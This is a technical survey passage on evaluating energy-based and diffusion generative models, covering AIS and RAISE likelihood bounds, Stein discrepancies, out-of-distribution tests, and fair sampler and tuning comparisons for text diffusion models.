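Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Radford Neal introduced in 2001, moves gradually from a simple distribution with a known Z to the model. The usual choice of simple distribution is uniform. The user picks numbers β that rise in K small steps from β₀ = 0 to β_K = 1, and the k-th intermediate distribution is proportional to exp(−β_k E(x)). Since β is 1/T, this is the model at a temperature that falls from infinity to 1. One run works as follows:

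1. Draw x uniformly, and set a weight w to the volume of the range that x can take.
2. For each k from 1 to K, multiply w by exp(−(β_k − β_{k−1})E(x)), then move x by a Markov chain step that leaves the k-th distribution unchanged.

The average of w over many runs estimates Z. With K = 1, the weight is the volume times exp(−E(x)) at a uniformly random point, so its expected value is the integral of exp(−E(x)), which is Z. Neal proved that the expected value is also exactly Z for any larger K, even if the chains lag behind the falling temperature. Adding steps only makes the weights vary less between runs.

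The estimate of log Z, however, tends to be too low. Suppose one mode contributes 90% of Z but only one run in a thousand reaches it. With 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that all of them miss the mode. The estimate is then about a tenth of Z, which makes every log-likelihood about 2.3 nats too high, and nothing looks wrong because the runs agree with one another. In the remaining cases, at least one run finds the mode and the estimate is at least nine times Z. These overestimates make the average estimate of Z correct over many repetitions.

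*Accurate and Conservative Estimates of MRF Log-likelihood using Reverse Annealing* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2014) explains why AIS tends to underestimate log Z. Its estimate of Z is unbiased, so by Jensen's inequality its estimate of log Z is, on average, no higher than the true value. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating log Z by more than b nats is below e^(−b), which is under 1% for b = 5. No such limit applies to underestimates. Since log Z is subtracted in the log-likelihood, a poor AIS run that underestimates it makes the model look better than it is. The paper cites errors of tens of nats, although competing models often differ by only about one.

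### A reverse estimator

Burda and colleagues propose a second estimator, RAISE, which usually errs in the opposite direction from AIS. It starts at a held-out example and runs the chain backwards, from T = 1 up to infinite temperature, while updating a weight similar to the one in AIS. The average weight is an unbiased estimate of the probability that a forward annealing run would end at that example. Taking the logarithm biases the estimate downward, as it does in AIS, but RAISE estimates the likelihood itself, so the error makes the model look worse. If AIS and RAISE agree, both are probably close to the true value.

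They tested the pair on restricted Boltzmann machines, small energy-based models with a layer of hidden on/off units. The table gives likelihoods for two models of handwritten digits, each with 500 hidden units. One was trained with a single sampling step per update, and the other with sampling chains that continued from one update to the next. The annealing started either from uniform noise or from independent pixels with the same average brightness as the training images.

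| Training | Start of annealing | RAISE | AIS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Uniform | −150.78 | −106.52 | 44.26 |
| Single step | Average brightness | −124.77 | −124.09 | 0.68 |
| Continued chains | Uniform | −101.07 | −99.99 | 1.08 |
| Continued chains | Average brightness | −101.26 | −101.28 | −0.02 |

All four rows used 100,000 intermediate distributions. For the first model, AIS from uniform noise was about 18 nats too high, but its estimates appeared to level off as the number of intermediate distributions grew, so someone who ran only AIS would have had no sign of the error. The starting point also changed the second model's measured lead over the first, which was 6.5 nats with AIS from uniform noise and about 23 nats according to the estimates that agree.

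RAISE measures the sampler distribution q of its annealing chains, not p, so its estimate can be too high if q fits the data better than p does. This happened with a model that put 93% of its probability on one configuration of its 20 hidden units. The annealing chains were more varied and therefore closer to the data. For a deeper model of handwritten characters, the RAISE estimate was at least 6 nats too high. RAISE is also slow because it needs new runs for every test example, whereas AIS estimates Z once.

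A stricter check also runs AIS in reverse to get an upper bound on log Z. *Evaluating Lossy Compression Rates of Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes this combination of forward and reverse runs, called bidirectional Monte Carlo. But the reverse run has to start from an exact sample of the model, and nobody can produce one for an energy-based model of images.

### Likelihoods of image models

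Du and Mordatch ran AIS and RAISE with 10,000 chains on energy-based models of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The pixels are continuous, so probability densities can exceed 1 and log-likelihoods can be positive.

| Model | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, chains always continued | 380.9 | 482 |
| GAN | 618.4 | 636.1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 985.0 | 997.1 |
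| NICE, a flow with exact likelihood | 1,980 | 1,980 |
| Energy-based, replay buffer | 1,925 | 2,218 |

The bounds show that the replay buffer improved the energy-based model, but not whether that model beats NICE, whose likelihood falls inside the 293-nat interval.

Du and Mordatch also varied the step size and a training penalty on large energies, and concluded that the likelihood was fairly insensitive to both. But the six intervals in that test are between 269 and 851 nats wide, and all contain the range from 1,925 to 2,009, so the models' likelihoods could be equal or differ by hundreds of nats.

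On CIFAR-10, more than 300,000 chains run over two days gave no useful estimate. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 pixels for each digit, and photographs are more varied than digits.

AIS therefore still has the sampling problem. It produces no images to score, but it runs Markov chains, and the user has to choose their number, the temperatures, the starting distribution and the type of move. For image models, AIS has stricter requirements than generation does. Its chains must follow the model down to T = 1, whereas most of the image samplers described earlier run at temperatures thousands of times lower. Its moves must also leave each intermediate distribution unchanged, which Langevin steps do only approximately without a Metropolis–Hastings test. The advantage over a sample score is that the user can tell from the two bounds when the chains have failed.

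### Stein's identity

A different kind of measure needs no chains at all. In one dimension, let f be any smooth function for which p(x)f(x) vanishes far from the origin. The integral of the derivative of pf is then zero. By the product rule, that derivative is p(f′ + f·(log p)′), so

⟨f′(x) + f(x)(log p)′(x)⟩_p = 0.

This is Stein's identity. In several dimensions, f is a vector field and the expression in brackets becomes ∇·f(x) + ∇log p(x)·f(x). For an energy-based model, ∇log p is −∇E, so Z does not appear.

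*Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (Liu, Mackey and Oates, 2026) illustrates the identity with the standard normal distribution, for which the expression is f′(x) − xf(x). If f(x) = x, the identity reduces to ⟨1 − x²⟩ = 0, which is true because the variance is 1. One can test whether this distribution fits a dataset by averaging 1 − x² over it. If the data have mean 0 and variance 2, the average is −1 rather than 0, so the model is wrong.

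A single f is not enough, since many other distributions also have ⟨x²⟩ = 1. Anastasiou, Barp and colleagues (2021), in *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics*, note that the identity can hold under a wrong distribution, so the choice of test functions matters. The Stein discrepancy is the largest violation over a whole set of functions:

S = max over f of ⟨∇·f(x) + ∇log p(x)·f(x)⟩_data.

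To see what S measures, write p_data for the density of the data. Stein's identity holds for p_data too, so subtracting it changes nothing and gives

S = max over f of ⟨(∇log p(x) − ∇log p_data(x))·f(x)⟩_data.

The discrepancy therefore compares the slopes of the two log densities where data occur. The size of f must be limited, because otherwise doubling f would double the score.

### A learned Stein discrepancy

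Grathwohl and colleagues (2020) train a neural network, the critic, to search for the best f. During training, they subtract a penalty λ⟨‖f(x)‖²⟩_data to keep the critic's output small. The ideal critic is then (∇log p − ∇log p_data)/(2λ), and at λ = 0.5 the discrepancy equals the average squared difference between the two gradients.

In the earlier example with two Gaussians, the data had variance 1, model A was correct and model B had variance 0.25. With the ideal critic and λ = 0.5, the discrepancy is 0 for A and 9 for B. No sampler setting can change these values, whereas the Fréchet distance was lower for B than for A at every step from 1 to 10.

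Because the critic learns from finite data, it can overfit. Grathwohl and colleagues trained one on 100 examples in ten dimensions, and its score on those examples soon exceeded the true discrepancy. They therefore use separate parts of the real data to train the critic, decide when to stop training it and calculate the final score. Computing ∇·f normally takes one backward pass per dimension, so during training they estimate it with a random vector, which takes a single pass.

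Grathwohl and colleagues first tested the measure on restricted Boltzmann machines with real-valued inputs in 50, 100 and 200 dimensions. They drew 1,000 samples from each machine to serve as data, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.06 to its weights. A good measure should be near zero for the unchanged machine and rise with the noise. They trained the critic on 800 samples and used 100 each for validation and scoring. The learned discrepancy rose reliably and stayed close to its theoretical value. It separated small changes more clearly than kernel Stein discrepancies, a version described below that needs no critic, even though the researchers had tuned the kernels' widths to the data.

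They also tested whether each measure could detect that the data did not come from the altered machine. In 50 dimensions, a test that compares the data with MCMC samples from the model did about as well as the others. In higher dimensions, it did worse than all the Stein tests, which needed no samples from the model.

The most informative experiment used a flow trained on MNIST, because a flow's likelihood can be computed exactly. Grathwohl and colleagues saved the model ten times during training. For each version, they used 8,000 test images to train the critic, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 to compute the discrepancy. The discrepancy fell along with the negative log-likelihood. The score matching objective, from an older training method that also avoids Z, did not follow the likelihood closely.

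This evidence is encouraging but limited. The ten versions all came from one training run, and they ranged from 2.0 to 1.8 bits per pixel. That is a difference of about 109 nats per image, so the test doesn't show whether the discrepancy can separate models that differ by a few nats. The disagreement with score matching is puzzling, because with an ideal critic both measures equal the same squared gradient difference, up to a constant. Either the critic was not ideal or the score-matching estimate was unreliable on these data.

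An imperfect critic also biases the estimate. The true discrepancy is a maximum over critics, so a critic that misses a model's flaws gives too low a value, apart from random error. A model with flaws that are hard to learn could then rank above a better one with obvious flaws. The results depend on the critic's size and training, as sample-based results depend on sampler settings, although evaluators can at least check a critic on held-out data.

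### Measuring the sampler's error

If samples from a chain replace the real data in the formula, the Stein discrepancy compares q with p, so it measures the sampler's error whether or not the model fits the data. In the Gaussian example, this discrepancy fell from 1.3 at step 4 to about 0.002 by step 50 for model A, and from 7.5 to about 0.04 for model B. Together with the comparison against data, these values show that model B's samples resembled the data at step 4 only because they were still far from model B, which explains the reversal.

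Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, use a version that doesn't require training a critic. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two points. If f is limited to functions built from the kernel, the largest violation has an exact formula. With s = ∇log p, the squared discrepancy is the average over all pairs of samples of

s(x)·s(x′)k + s(x)·∇_{x′}k + s(x′)·∇_x k + ∇_x·∇_{x′}k.

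They used the kernel Stein discrepancy to choose ε, a setting of a sampler that saves time by using only part of the dataset in each step. A larger ε gives more samples for the same computation but makes them less accurate. Effective sample size, a standard measure of how much independent information a chain contains, was highest at ε = 0.1, the largest value tested. The kernel Stein discrepancy was lowest at ε = 0.01. Plots supported choosing 0.01, because the samples at 0.1 were far too spread out and those at 0 were too few to cover the second mode. Effective sample size doesn't detect convergence to the wrong distribution, so it didn't reveal the excess spread at 0.1.

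Another test compared two approximate samplers for a statistical model with 51 parameters. The slightly slower sampler had the lower discrepancy, and comparison with a long run of a trusted sampler confirmed that it was more accurate.

Gorham and Mackey proved that in three or more dimensions, discrepancies based on the popular Gaussian kernel can fall to zero for samples that spread out ever further and never approach the target. The kernel they recommend, (1 + ‖x − x′‖²)^(−1/2), decays more slowly and avoids this problem for a large class of targets. They also tested whether each kernel could detect a random shift in one coordinate of 500 normally distributed samples. The Gaussian kernel detected it every time in 2 dimensions but only 2% of the time in 25, while their kernel detected it every time in both. A small photograph has 3,072 dimensions, far more than the 25 in this test.

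### The relative weights of modes

Measures based on the gradient of log p are almost insensitive to how much probability each well-separated mode holds. Suppose p = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are modes that hardly overlap. Near the first mode, log p ≈ log w + log p₁, and taking the gradient removes the constant log w.

In one example, the data are split evenly between two bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres 10 apart, but the model puts 90% of its probability in one and 10% in the other. Its average log-likelihood is 0.51 nats lower than with the right split. The Stein discrepancy with an ideal critic and λ = 0.5 is only about 0.000015, the same as if the model had the right split but were shifted by 0.004. Nearly all of that discrepancy comes from the region midway between the centres, where a test set of 10,000 examples would almost certainly have no points.

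When modes overlap, the problem is much smaller. Gorham and Mackey took samples from only one of two modes whose centres were 3 standard deviations apart, and their discrepancy stayed well above zero. Adding noise to the data and the model would make distant modes overlap too, but this requires the gradient of the model's noised distribution, which a diffusion model provides directly and an energy function doesn't.

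Likelihood depends on how much probability the model gives each mode, but annealed importance sampling (AIS) can estimate it only if its samples reach every important mode. For image models with many separate modes, neither approach can currently check these probabilities with little computation.

### Likelihood and sample quality

Even an exact likelihood would not determine sample quality. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, argue that likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent for high-dimensional data. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats their best-known example, a model that outputs white noise 99% of the time and good images otherwise. If the good model has density p, the mixture's density is at least 0.01p everywhere, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats below the good model's.

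For a CIFAR-10 image, 4.6 nats is about 0.002 bits per number, which is easy to overlook in a results table even though nearly every sample is worthless. A lookup table that returns stored training images fails in the opposite way. Its samples look perfect, but it gives new images almost no probability.

The Stein discrepancy is even worse at detecting the noisy model's failure. Near real images, the noise adds almost nothing to the density, which is therefore about 0.01p, and the factor of 0.01 disappears from the gradient of the log-density. The noise acts as a distant mode that has 99% of the probability but contains no held-out data. A few samples would reveal the failure immediately.

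This example is extreme, and how convincing it is depends on the models being compared. A loss of 4.6 nats would stand out among the restricted Boltzmann machines above, where rival models can differ by a nat. In practice the conflict is often milder. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* reports that diffusion models with better likelihoods often have slightly worse FIDs, but its own model had the best likelihood and, among models of similar likelihood, the lowest FID. For language models, Pynadath and colleagues consider likelihood a useful guide to how well large models will perform after further training, but less relevant for small models that won't be trained further.

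### Comparing likelihoods across model families

Many models provide only a bound on the likelihood. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models produce x through hidden variables z, such as the noisier versions of an image. Their likelihood satisfies

log p(x) = L(x) + KL(r(z|x)‖p(z|x)),

where L is the bound that training maximises and r is a chosen approximation to the distribution of z given x. The second term, the slack, is never negative and usually impossible to calculate. Pynadath and colleagues point out that it differs between models with different hidden variables, so comparing their bounds is unreliable. If one model has a true log-likelihood of −100 and a slack of 5, and another has −102 and a slack of 1, the bounds are −105 and −103, and the worse model appears to win.

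Autoregressive models and flows have exact likelihoods, which gives them an advantage over models evaluated by a lower bound. With annealed importance sampling (AIS), the direction of the error depends on the model family. AIS tends to underestimate the normalising constant Z of an energy-based model, which makes the likelihood too high. For a variational autoencoder, it estimates the probability of the test example directly and tends to make it too low. Comparing the two with AIS therefore tends to favour the energy-based model.

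The GAN and autoencoder figures in the MNIST table come from *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (Wu, Burda and colleagues, 2016), which extended AIS to networks that turn a random code into an image. A GAN's possible outputs usually form a thin surface in the space of all images, so a new photograph almost never lies on it. To get a usable likelihood, the evaluator has to assume some noise around each output, and the result depends on that noise. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) notes that the method needs extra assumptions and that later work found its estimates poor in some cases.

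Some models don't assign probabilities to the same objects. TEM's energy function applies to images compressed to 4,096 numbers, so its density can't be compared with a pixel model's. The Stein discrepancy has a similar limitation, because doubling every coordinate halves the gradients and divides the ideal score at a given λ by four. When bounds aren't comparable, text researchers often use generative perplexity, which makes the evaluation depend on the sampler again.

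### Task-based tests

Another approach is to test the energy function on a task. One example is out-of-distribution detection, which Lee and colleagues used to test TEM's energy. The usual score, AUROC, is the share of image pairs that the energies rank correctly, and guessing gives 0.5. Du and Mordatch compared CIFAR-10 test images with five other sets:

| Other images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy-based model |
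|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Single-colour images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Random noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The energy-based model has the best average, but it does worse than guessing on textures and single-colour images. Excluding the random noise, which every model detects perfectly, its average is 0.53.

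Du and Mordatch suggest that this test can replace likelihood. The other two columns give reason to doubt this, since PixelCNN++ and Glow are trained to maximise exact likelihood and still do badly. Even a perfect model could fail the test. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, whose centre corresponds to a plain grey image. The density at the centre is about e^1536 times that of a typical sample, so a perfect model gives grey images a higher density than virtually any real example, and its AUROC on them is close to 0.

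On ImageNet, the ranking by AUROC also disagrees with sample quality. Lee and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.598 for DiT, 0.573 for SiT and 0.549 for SiT with REPA, the reverse of the models' ranking by unguided FID. TEM's average was higher than all three. Part of its lead may reflect the scoring procedure, because diffusion models don't provide an energy and had to be scored separately.

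AUROC depends only on the order of the energies, so it also doesn't measure whether the model is correct at T = 1. Doubling every energy leaves the score unchanged, even though doing so is equivalent to halving the temperature and can greatly reduce the diversity of p.

Classification is a similarly limited test. Du and Mordatch labelled CIFAR-10 images by choosing the class with the lowest energy and got 49.6% right, compared with 10% for guessing. This tests the energy differences between labels for the same image, but not those between different images.

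Other tasks require a sampler. Lee and colleagues added energies together to generate scenes with objects in several specified places. With two objects, their model succeeded in 76.6% of scenes, compared with 59.8% for a diffusion method. With three, the rates fell to 27.4% and 26.2%. Their model's failures could come from the summed energy or from chains that never reached its low-energy regions. Theis and colleagues recommend evaluating a model directly on its intended application, which for an application like this one means evaluating the model and sampler together.

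## Comparing models fairly by their samples

A fair comparison starts with deciding whether to rank the densities p that the models define or the distributions q that users get by running each model with its sampler. The two rankings can have different winners, and they need different evidence.

### Judging p or judging q

Someone who only wants images or text from a finished generator should judge q. The evaluator runs each model with the sampler, settings and computing budget that users will have, and scores the output. Chains that stop before converging are acceptable as long as users stop them at the same point. Nijkamp and colleagues take this view furthest by keeping the short chain as their model and discarding p after training. Some text researchers also prefer to judge q. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) notes that likelihood doesn't directly measure sample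 quality when the sampler is approximate. In *CANDI*, Pynadath and colleagues avoid likelihoods because they assume infinitely small steps, while users take a limited number.

Some applications, such as detecting unusual inputs, use the energy function itself, so they depend on the density p being accurate. Evidence of that accuracy has to come from a held-out likelihood, a Stein discrepancy or samples from converged chains. A good FID from short chains is not enough. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) complain in *EBM Life Cycle* that people sometimes treat realistic images as proof of an accurate density.

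Hill and colleagues trained separate energy-based models for different chain lengths. They recommend about 20 to 200 steps for generating images and at least 50,000 for modelling the density. On CIFAR-10, their image-generation model had an FID of 22.1 and their density model had an FID of 49.2 after 100,000 steps, but part of the gap arises because they scored the density model on only 5,000 images instead of 50,000. They hope one model will eventually do both, but find that the two goals tend to conflict for now.

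Some uses fit neither category. Hill and colleagues also used chains of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 steps to clean images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. The chain has to remove the alteration while keeping the object recognisable, and its behaviour after that doesn't matter. The natural test is the classifier's accuracy on the cleaned images, which was 56.7% on CIFAR-10 under a strong attack.

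### Frontier comparison

A frontier comparison evaluates q at many sampler settings instead of one. The evaluator varies a setting such as the softmax temperature and plots each model's quality against its diversity as a curve. The evaluator can then compare the models' quality at equal diversity, or their diversity at equal quality.

For text, the argument for this method follows from the split of generative perplexity into divergence and entropy. Let two generators q₁ and q₂ have perplexities P₁ and P₂ under the same reference model R, on texts of n tokens. Then

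KL(q₁‖R) − KL(q₂‖R) = n log(P₁/P₂) − [H(q₁) − H(q₂)].

A generator is closer to R than another if it has lower perplexity at equal entropy, or higher entropy at equal perplexity. If it has both lower perplexity and higher entropy, it is closer without any matching. If one generator has lower perplexity and the other has higher entropy, which one is closer depends on the sizes of the two differences.

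Pynadath and colleagues list three assumptions behind this argument in *Generative Frontiers*:

- The reference model is a good stand-in for the data.
- Generative perplexity ranks the generators' cross-entropies correctly.
- Unigram entropy ranks their true entropies correctly.

The second holds almost automatically, because generative perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, estimated from samples. The third fails for generators that repeat themselves across samples, such as the earlier program that cycles through common tokens. The first is also less safe than it seems, as a later comparison shows when the reference model changes.

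*Generative Frontiers* compares Duo, MDLM and CANDI at matched entropy and at matched perplexity. At a unigram entropy of 5.432, the mean for real OpenWebText, Duo has the lowest perplexity. At a perplexity of 17.54, about what an autoregressive model achieves on real text, CANDI has the highest entropy. Duo's and CANDI's curves therefore cross. In the *CANDI* paper, which used 8 to 64 network calls, they cross at a perplexity of about 40.

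The comparison at equal entropy is probably more useful. Lowering the temperature normally reduces perplexity and entropy together, and Duo still leads at the entropy of real text. CANDI leads below the crossing, including at a perplexity of 17.54, where the samples are therefore probably less varied than real text.

### A frontier comparison with error bars

Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, used frontiers to evaluate Simplax, a new text diffusion model. For each model and number of calls, they tried 15 temperatures from 0.84 to 1.12 and chose the one whose unigram entropy was closest to 5.44, the value they report for OpenWebText. They generated 1,024 texts at each setting.

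With 1,024 calls, the better version of Simplax had a perplexity of 42.8 ± 0.4, against 55.1 ± 0.5 for MDLM. An autoregressive model scored 22.8 ± 0.3. The ± values are standard errors estimated with a bootstrap, which draws 1,024 texts with replacement from the original 1,024, recalculates the perplexity, and repeats this 10,000 times. The standard error is the standard deviation of the 10,000 results.

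These errors cover only the random variation in which texts the sampler produced at the chosen temperature. As Sakurai and colleagues say, they leave out the choice of temperature and the variation between independent runs. One inconsistency suggests that the omitted errors can be much larger. For UDLM, an earlier model that Simplax builds on, the main results give a perplexity of 62.9 with 128 calls, but the table with error bars gives 55.0 ± 0.5. The difference is about 16 standard errors, and it changes the ranking. The better version of Simplax scored 56.5, which is better than UDLM's first figure but worse than its second.

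The results also conflict with *Generative Frontiers*, where Duo leads at equal entropy. With 128 calls, Sakurai and colleagues measured a perplexity of 93.9 for Duo, worse than CANDI's 67.2 and MDLM's 65.4. CANDI beats Duo in their tests at every number of calls from 8 to 1,024. With 1,024 calls, Duo's perplexity was 88.9 in their tests and 90.8, at an entropy of 5.43, in Franca and Tong's. This agreement makes Duo's lead at equal entropy doubtful. A different checkpoint, sampler or numerical precision could explain the discrepancy with *Generative Frontiers*.

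The choice of reference model can also change which model scores better. With 1,024 calls and GPT-2 Large as the reference, LangFlow's perplexity is 30% higher than that of Simplax trained from scratch. With Llama-2 7B as the reference, LangFlow's perplexity on the same texts is 5% lower than Simplax's.

### Limits of frontiers

Most frontiers vary only one setting, and changing another, such as the solver or step count, can move the whole curve. *UNIFUSION* (2026), which turns autoregressive language models into diffusion models, varied the number of steps instead of the temperature. Going from 16 to 256 steps lowered its medium-sized model's perplexity from 128.8 to 71.5 and slightly raised its unigram entropy, from 5.64 to 5.67. By these measures, the extra steps improved quality without reducing diversity.

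Varying two settings compares models more fairly but takes more computation. In a test on generating small molecules, Pynadath and colleagues drew each curve by varying the guidance strength, repeated this at different temperatures, and kept the best curve for each method.

Some models can't reach the entropy chosen for a comparison. Sakurai and colleagues tried 15 guidance scales from 0 to 10 for ELF, a continuous model of text, instead of varying its temperature, which affects only its final step. ELF's entropy never reached 5.44, the entropy of real text, at any number of calls. ELF had lower perplexity than Simplax at the lower entropies where their curves overlapped, but this doesn't show which model would do better at the entropy of real text.

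Small mismatches in entropy matter less when the gap in perplexity is large. *UNIFUSION* reports a perplexity of 97.8 and a unigram entropy of 5.263 for its small model, compared with 117.3 and 5.279 for a competitor, DiffuGPT-S. The log-perplexities differ by 0.18 nats per token and the entropies by only 0.016. The true entropy gap would have to be about 11 times as large as the measured one to reverse the order.

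A better diversity measure would help more. Franca and Tong suggest adding position-wise entropy. For each position in the text, the evaluator counts how often each token appears across all the samples, calculates the entropy of those frequencies, and averages over positions. A generator that always writes the same text scores zero, even if that text has a varied vocabulary. But position-wise entropy can't detect copying within a text. One of Franca and Tong's test programs fills half of each text with random common words and then copies them into the other half.

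Frontiers may also be too coarse to separate good models from slightly better ones. Pynadath and colleagues found almost the same curves for models trained for 50,000 and 1,000,000 steps. They suggest that models of this size may stop improving, or that generative perplexity may not measure the improvement.

### Grids of models and samplers

If two models can share samplers, testing each model's weights with each sampler shows whether an improvement comes from the weights or the sampler. Sakurai and colleagues did this for UDLM and Simplax. Simplax can use UDLM's sampler because it corrupts text in the same way and only adds a variable to the process. Its weights in this test came from 800,000 steps of UDLM training followed by 200,000 steps of Simplax training. The table gives generative perplexities at the temperature closest to the target entropy.

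| Weights | Sampler | 16 calls | 128 calls | 1,024 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDLM | UDLM | 186.0 | 62.9 | 59.2 |
| UDLM | Simplax | 82.8 | 80.4 | 217.8 |
| Simplax | UDLM | 184.3 | 54.8 | 55.4 |
| Simplax | Simplax | 81.5 | 56.5 | 42.8 |

With 16 calls, Simplax's perplexity is less than half of UDLM's when each model uses its own sampler. The grid shows that almost all of this gain comes from Simplax's sampler, because UDLM's weights do nearly as well with it. This comparison is approximate, since UDLM's result with its own sampler has an entropy of 5.53, which is too high for an exact match. With 1,024 calls, Simplax's sampler improves the results from Simplax's weights but makes those from UDLM's weights far worse.

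The Simplax weights score better with both samplers at all three budgets, which is stronger evidence for them than a single pair of scores. But their lead is about 1% with 16 calls, and with 128 calls and UDLM's sampler it would almost vanish if UDLM's correct score were the 55.0 from the table with error bars.

A grid is impossible when the models need different kinds of sampler. A diffusion sampler needs a network that accepts noise levels, so TEM and DiT can't simply exchange samplers. The evaluator can still vary the settings of each model's own sampler over a comparable range.

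### Equal computation

Comparing models at an equal number of function evaluations (NFE) prevents one model from scoring better merely because it takes more sampling steps. NFE should count network calls rather than steps, since a Heun step usually takes two calls and guidance doubles the number. For an energy-based model, it should also include the backward pass that computes the gradient.

Models that make the same number of calls can still take different amounts of time to generate samples. Sakurai and colleagues timed batches of 16 texts on one H200 graphics processor. With 1,024 calls, MDLM took 35 seconds, Simplax 48 and LangFlow 75. LangFlow is slower partly because each of its updates involves a large matrix with an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

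The autoregressive model stores and reuses earlier calculations, so its 1,024 steps took only 8.5 seconds. MDLM can make about 250 calls in that time. Since the autoregressive model also had the best perplexity at matched entropy, the diffusion models could have an advantage in this test only at budgets below 8.5 seconds.

Comparing models at a single budget isn't enough, because extra calls don't always improve the samples. Franca and Tong found that ELF-B, a version of ELF, behaves much like CoBit-M. With more calls, its generative perplexity fell below that of real text, while its samples moved further from real text and repeated more words.

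### Equal tuning

Trying more settings gives a method more chances to score well by luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 10 scores will then be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, examined a case of unequal tuning. Min-p is a sampler for language models that discards any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had reported that it gave better and more diverse text than older samplers. But on a creative-writing test, they had tried more than twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, which keeps the most probable tokens up to a chosen total probability, and over ten times as many as for basic sampling,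 which adjusts only the temperature.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own comparison of samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested 31 temperatures and, for every sampler except basic sampling, six values of its extra setting. To give every sampler the same amount of tuning, they drew N of its settings at random and recorded the best score, repeating this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. When they repeated the runs with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher than the others for 2 of 12 language models.

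This is good evidence that min-p had no general advantage in accuracy on these problems, but the test doesn't measure diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues examined diversity by reanalysing the human ratings from the original paper. They made 12 comparisons of min-p with the other samplers, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Only one remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

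Trying the same number of settings for each sampler doesn't remove the upward bias in the best score. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the best settings and reported their scores on the same benchmark, so the bias remains but should affect the samplers similarly. It would be cleaner to choose the settings on one set of problems and report the score on another. For image models, the evaluator can split the real images into two reference sets, tune on the first, and generate new samples to compare with the second.

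Even under a shared search plan, some samplers can get more combinations of settings to try than others. *HyperMC* (2026) describes a test that tuned six MCMC samplers by kernel Stein discrepancy. Each sampler had the same 12 step sizes, the same three choices of how much data to use per step, and a limit of 10 seconds, based on the slowest sampler. This gave most samplers 36 combinations, but one had an extra setting with two values and so got 72. The tuning procedure ran every combination briefly, dropped the worst, and spent the remaining time on the better ones. This kind of procedure makes it practical to fix the total tuning time for each method instead of the number of combinations.

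### What to report

Readers can repeat a comparison only if they know every setting that affects q. For image and text models, a complete report includes:

- the number of steps and network calls, with the rule for counting them;
- the step size and noise scale as actual multipliers, with any clipping or rescaling of the gradient;
- the starting distribution, including any steps inherited from a replay buffer;
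- the guidance scale and the noise levels at which the sampler applies it;
- the softmax temperature and the rule for choosing the final tokens;
- the numerical precision of the network and of the random draws.

Sakurai and colleagues' paper is a good example because it lists each model's sampler and final decoding rule, and states which calculations use 16, 32 or 64 bits. These details can affect the results. For instance, the model S-FLM always picks the most probable token in the last step, whereas MDLM and Duo draw theirs at random.

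The evaluation also has settings: the number of samples, the reference data and the network that scores the samples. Franca and Tong recommend checking the score by running it on a few deliberately bad generators and making sure that it ranks them last.

### Convergence checks for chains

An evaluator who wants to rank the densities p first has to show that the chains have converged. The most direct check is to run them for longer. *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) found that, late in training, sample quality peaked after about as many sampling steps as the training chains had taken, then declined. This peak disappeared when the training chains were long enough to converge. A score that peaks near the length of the training chains therefore suggests that the model depends on its short sampler.

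Hill and colleagues extended the chains of their density models from 100,000 steps to 1,000,000. FID rose from 49.2 to 51.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 37.4 to 45.9 on celebrity faces, but fell from 82.3 to 77.8 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 chains were nearly stable, but the face chains were still drifting after 100,000 steps. Since these chains started from images made by a trained generator, they may have kept some of the generator's diversity without mixing. They call realistic long-run samples necessary but not sufficient evidence of an accurate density.

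A second check is to start some chains from noise and others from real data. If the two groups end with different statistics, at least one has not converged. It is particularly useful for models trained on chains that started from data or stored samples. According to *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, such models tend to produce images that look alike when their chains start from noise.

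The third check compares the average energy of the samples with that of held-out data. If the model is accurate and the chains have converged, the two averages are equal. A large gap means that the model is wrong, the chains have not converged, or both. But a small gap is only weak evidence that neither problem exists, because training can bring the averages together within a few updates even when the chains are far from p.

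The earlier example with two Gaussian models shows why the checks work better together. The data have variance 1, model A is correct, and model B has variance 0.25. The sampler uses η = 0.05 with matched noise, and the chains start from noise with variance 4. The energy gap is the samples' average energy minus the data's average energy.

| Model | Steps | Variance, noise start | Variance, data start | Energy gap, noise start |
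|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| A | 20 | 1.41 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| A | 100 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| B | 20 | 0.28 | 0.28 | −1.44 |
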